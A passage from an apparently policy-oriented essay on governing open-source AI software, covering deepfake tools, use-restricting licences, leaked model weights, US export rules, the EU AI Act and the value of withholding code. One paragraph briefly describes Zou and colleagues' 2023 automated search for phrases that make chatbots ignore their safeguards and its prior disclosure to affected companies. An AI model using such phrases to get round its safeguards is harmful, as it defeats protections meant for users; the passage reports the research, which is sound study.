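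Widder and colleagues distinguish harms that come from how a program works, such as performing badly on dark skin, from harms that come from what people do with it. The developers felt able to deal with problems in the program itself, since anyone could inspect the code and suggest a correction. They felt much less responsible for how people used it, and much less able to influence that use, partly because open-source licences permit every use. They also believed that deepfake technology was inevitable and that somebody else would carry on if they stopped.

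The developers had some control over their own community. They could state which uses they opposed, refuse to help people who were making pornography, and remove those people from their forums. This probably stopped some beginners, because the software was awkward to use and many people needed help, but it did not stop users who never asked for any. Users can also get around technical safeguards, since anyone who dislikes a watermark or a nudity filter can delete its code and publish the altered version.

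The belief that deepfakes were inevitable is only partly right. Once the basic method was public, somebody was bound to write a program for it, but the developers still affected how many people could make deepfakes. A fast, well-documented program with a helpful community reaches many more people than a rough one, as the effect of ready-made libraries on Yue and colleagues' contestants would suggest.

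Once code is released, the websites that host it have most of the remaining control over it. In 2024, GitHub banned projects that promote non-consensual sexual deepfakes and removed some of them. *Wired* reported in January 2025 that copies and similar programs were still easy to find there. Removals still have some value because they make such programs a little harder for non-experts to obtain.

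### Licences that restrict use

Some developers try to prevent misuse by forbidding it in the licence. An early example, for a data format called JSON, required people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". Its author, Douglas Crockford, has said that IBM's lawyers asked for an exemption and that he gave the company permission to use one of his programs for evil. The Apache Software Foundation later stopped its projects from including code under this licence because its terms were unclear.

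The Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, are more precise. BLOOM's licence, for instance, forbids uses such as generating false information to harm others, and requires anyone who passes on the model or a modified version to impose the same restrictions. Such a licence isn't open source in the usual sense, because the Open Source Initiative's definition doesn't allow a licence to exclude any field of use. That discourages companies and large free-software projects from using the code, even when they intend no harm.

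Licence restrictions are hard to enforce, which is their main weakness. The copyright holder has to discover the misuse, identify the person responsible and sue in a country whose courts will act. Restrictions on commercial use work fairly well because companies are easy to find, have money to lose and employ cautious lawyers. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter someone making deepfakes of a classmate. Even a large company may be unable to stop misuse of its model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Meta's LLaMA model for military intelligence, although Meta's terms forbade military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but couldn't take the model back.

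Copyright protects the text of a program but not the method behind it, so Boltz-1's developers could follow the published description of AlphaFold 3 and choose any licence for their own program. Patents can cover methods, but they require the method to be published, are expensive to obtain in many countries, and give no protection where the owner hasn't applied.

Developers can also give the files only to approved applicants, as DeepMind does with AlphaFold 3's weights. This screens out some people, but it depends on every recipient keeping the files private. Meta tried it with LLaMA in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights publicly within about a week. Training code is much smaller than a set of weights and just as easy to copy.

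A licence can also delay open access. Under the Business Source License, which several database companies use, anyone can read and test the code, but commercial use needs permission until a fixed date, at most four years away, when the code becomes open source. The delay protects a company's sales for a while but does not slow a rival who learns from the code and writes another version.

### American export rules

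The US Export Administration Regulations, which restrict exports of advanced chips, also cover software. With few exceptions, they don't apply to software that its owner has published, meaning made available to the public with no restrictions on sharing it further. Since 2019, American companies have needed a licence to send Huawei anything the regulations cover, which can include an ordinary private training library, but Huawei can download PyTorch without a licence because it is published.

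Export rules make it legally simpler for a developer to publish code for everyone than to share it cautiously with a few users. Code that goes only to selected users does not count as published, so the developer has to check whether each foreign recipient needs a licence. Putting the same code on a public website removes the need to check.

The US government has occasionally restricted AI software directly. In January 2020 it began requiring licences to export certain programs that train neural networks to find objects in satellite images, but the exemption for published code still applied. A rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not openly published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule.

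Congress or the Commerce Department could narrow the exemption, but American courts might object. In *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Courts also consider the government's reasons, so some restrictions may still be allowed, but a ban on publishing a training library would need better evidence of harm than anyone has for PyTorch or Megatron-LM. An American rule also wouldn't bind a developer in Beijing or Paris who published an equivalent.

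### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models, so it has little effect on publishers of libraries such as vLLM. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants, must normally agree in writing to give the system's provider the information it needs. The Act exempts suppliers from this requirement if they publish their tools or components, other than general-purpose models, under a free and open-source licence.

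Complete AI systems under such a licence are also exempt, unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits, or fall under its transparency rules, which include labelling deepfakes. Developers of open general-purpose models don't have to prepare the technical documentation required of others if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, and the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk.

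Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't count as open source, though an open-source licence may reasonably restrict especially dangerous uses. A developer with a non-commercial licence like AlphaFold 3's would therefore get no relief from the Act's documentation duties. Overall, the Act gives model developers a mild reason to publish more, because full openness reduces their paperwork.

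An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. Since the open-source exemption doesn't cover prohibited practices, the new bans should also apply to free programs made to generate such material. Whether they cover a general face-swapping library is less certain. Authorities would also have to find a responsible person within their jurisdiction, which is difficult when the developers are anonymous volunteers and hundreds of copies of the code already exist.

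### When withholding gains time

Developers can keep code private without relying on a law or a licence. Whether this delays others depends mainly on how many groups could rebuild the code and would publish the result. If each of n groups would take 24 months on average, they work independently, and each one's chance of finishing stays constant over time, the average wait for the first to finish is 24/n months. That is 24 months with one group, six with four and two with 12. Real groups need some minimum time, so the two-month figure is too low, but a developer who considers only how long a typical competitor would take will overestimate the delay.

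Leaving a method unpublished makes it harder for every group to reproduce. AlphaFold 3's imitators knew what to build, whereas anyone imitating a frontier laboratory's private training system would also have to work out the design. Even so, withholding the method may not delay others much once they know the result is possible. OpenAI explained little about o1, yet DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. The secrets that last longest are probably those that nobody outside has heard of, but outsiders can't check them, so all the benefits of scrutiny are lost.

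Withholding software will cause only a short delay if a company is about to publish something similar for commercial reasons, as Nvidia might with an attention kernel. A system for coordinating training across tens of thousands of processors is a better candidate for withholding, because only a few organisations have the machines to develop and test one, and they publish little about their systems.

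A delay also helps only if someone uses the extra time. When Google's Project Zero, a computer-security team, finds a flaw in another company's software, it normally gives the company 90 days to repair it before publishing the details. This works well because a particular company can fix the flaw and has a deadline for doing so. Andy Zou and colleagues did something similar in 2023 with a program that automatically finds phrases that make chatbots ignore their safeguards. They told the companies whose models they had attacked before publishing the method and code. The companies could block the particular phrases in the paper but had no general remedy, so a longer delay would not necessarily have helped.

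In 2019, OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months because it worried that people would use the model to write misleading text. During that time, outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how to detect it. Six months after the first release, two Brown University students trained their own version of the largest model. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the last version, so the delay may not have prevented much harm, but the researchers did learn from it.

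For frontier training software, the best use of the time would be the kind of safety work in Bostrom's example, which a developer can do only while it has a lead. The developer would have to pause for this work instead of using its lead to build a more capable system. Bostrom suggests letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety research and supervise its plans without making all its technical details public. For example, a laboratory could let independent evaluators inspect its private code under a confidentiality agreement, so that they could check how it was using its lead without helping its rivals catch up.
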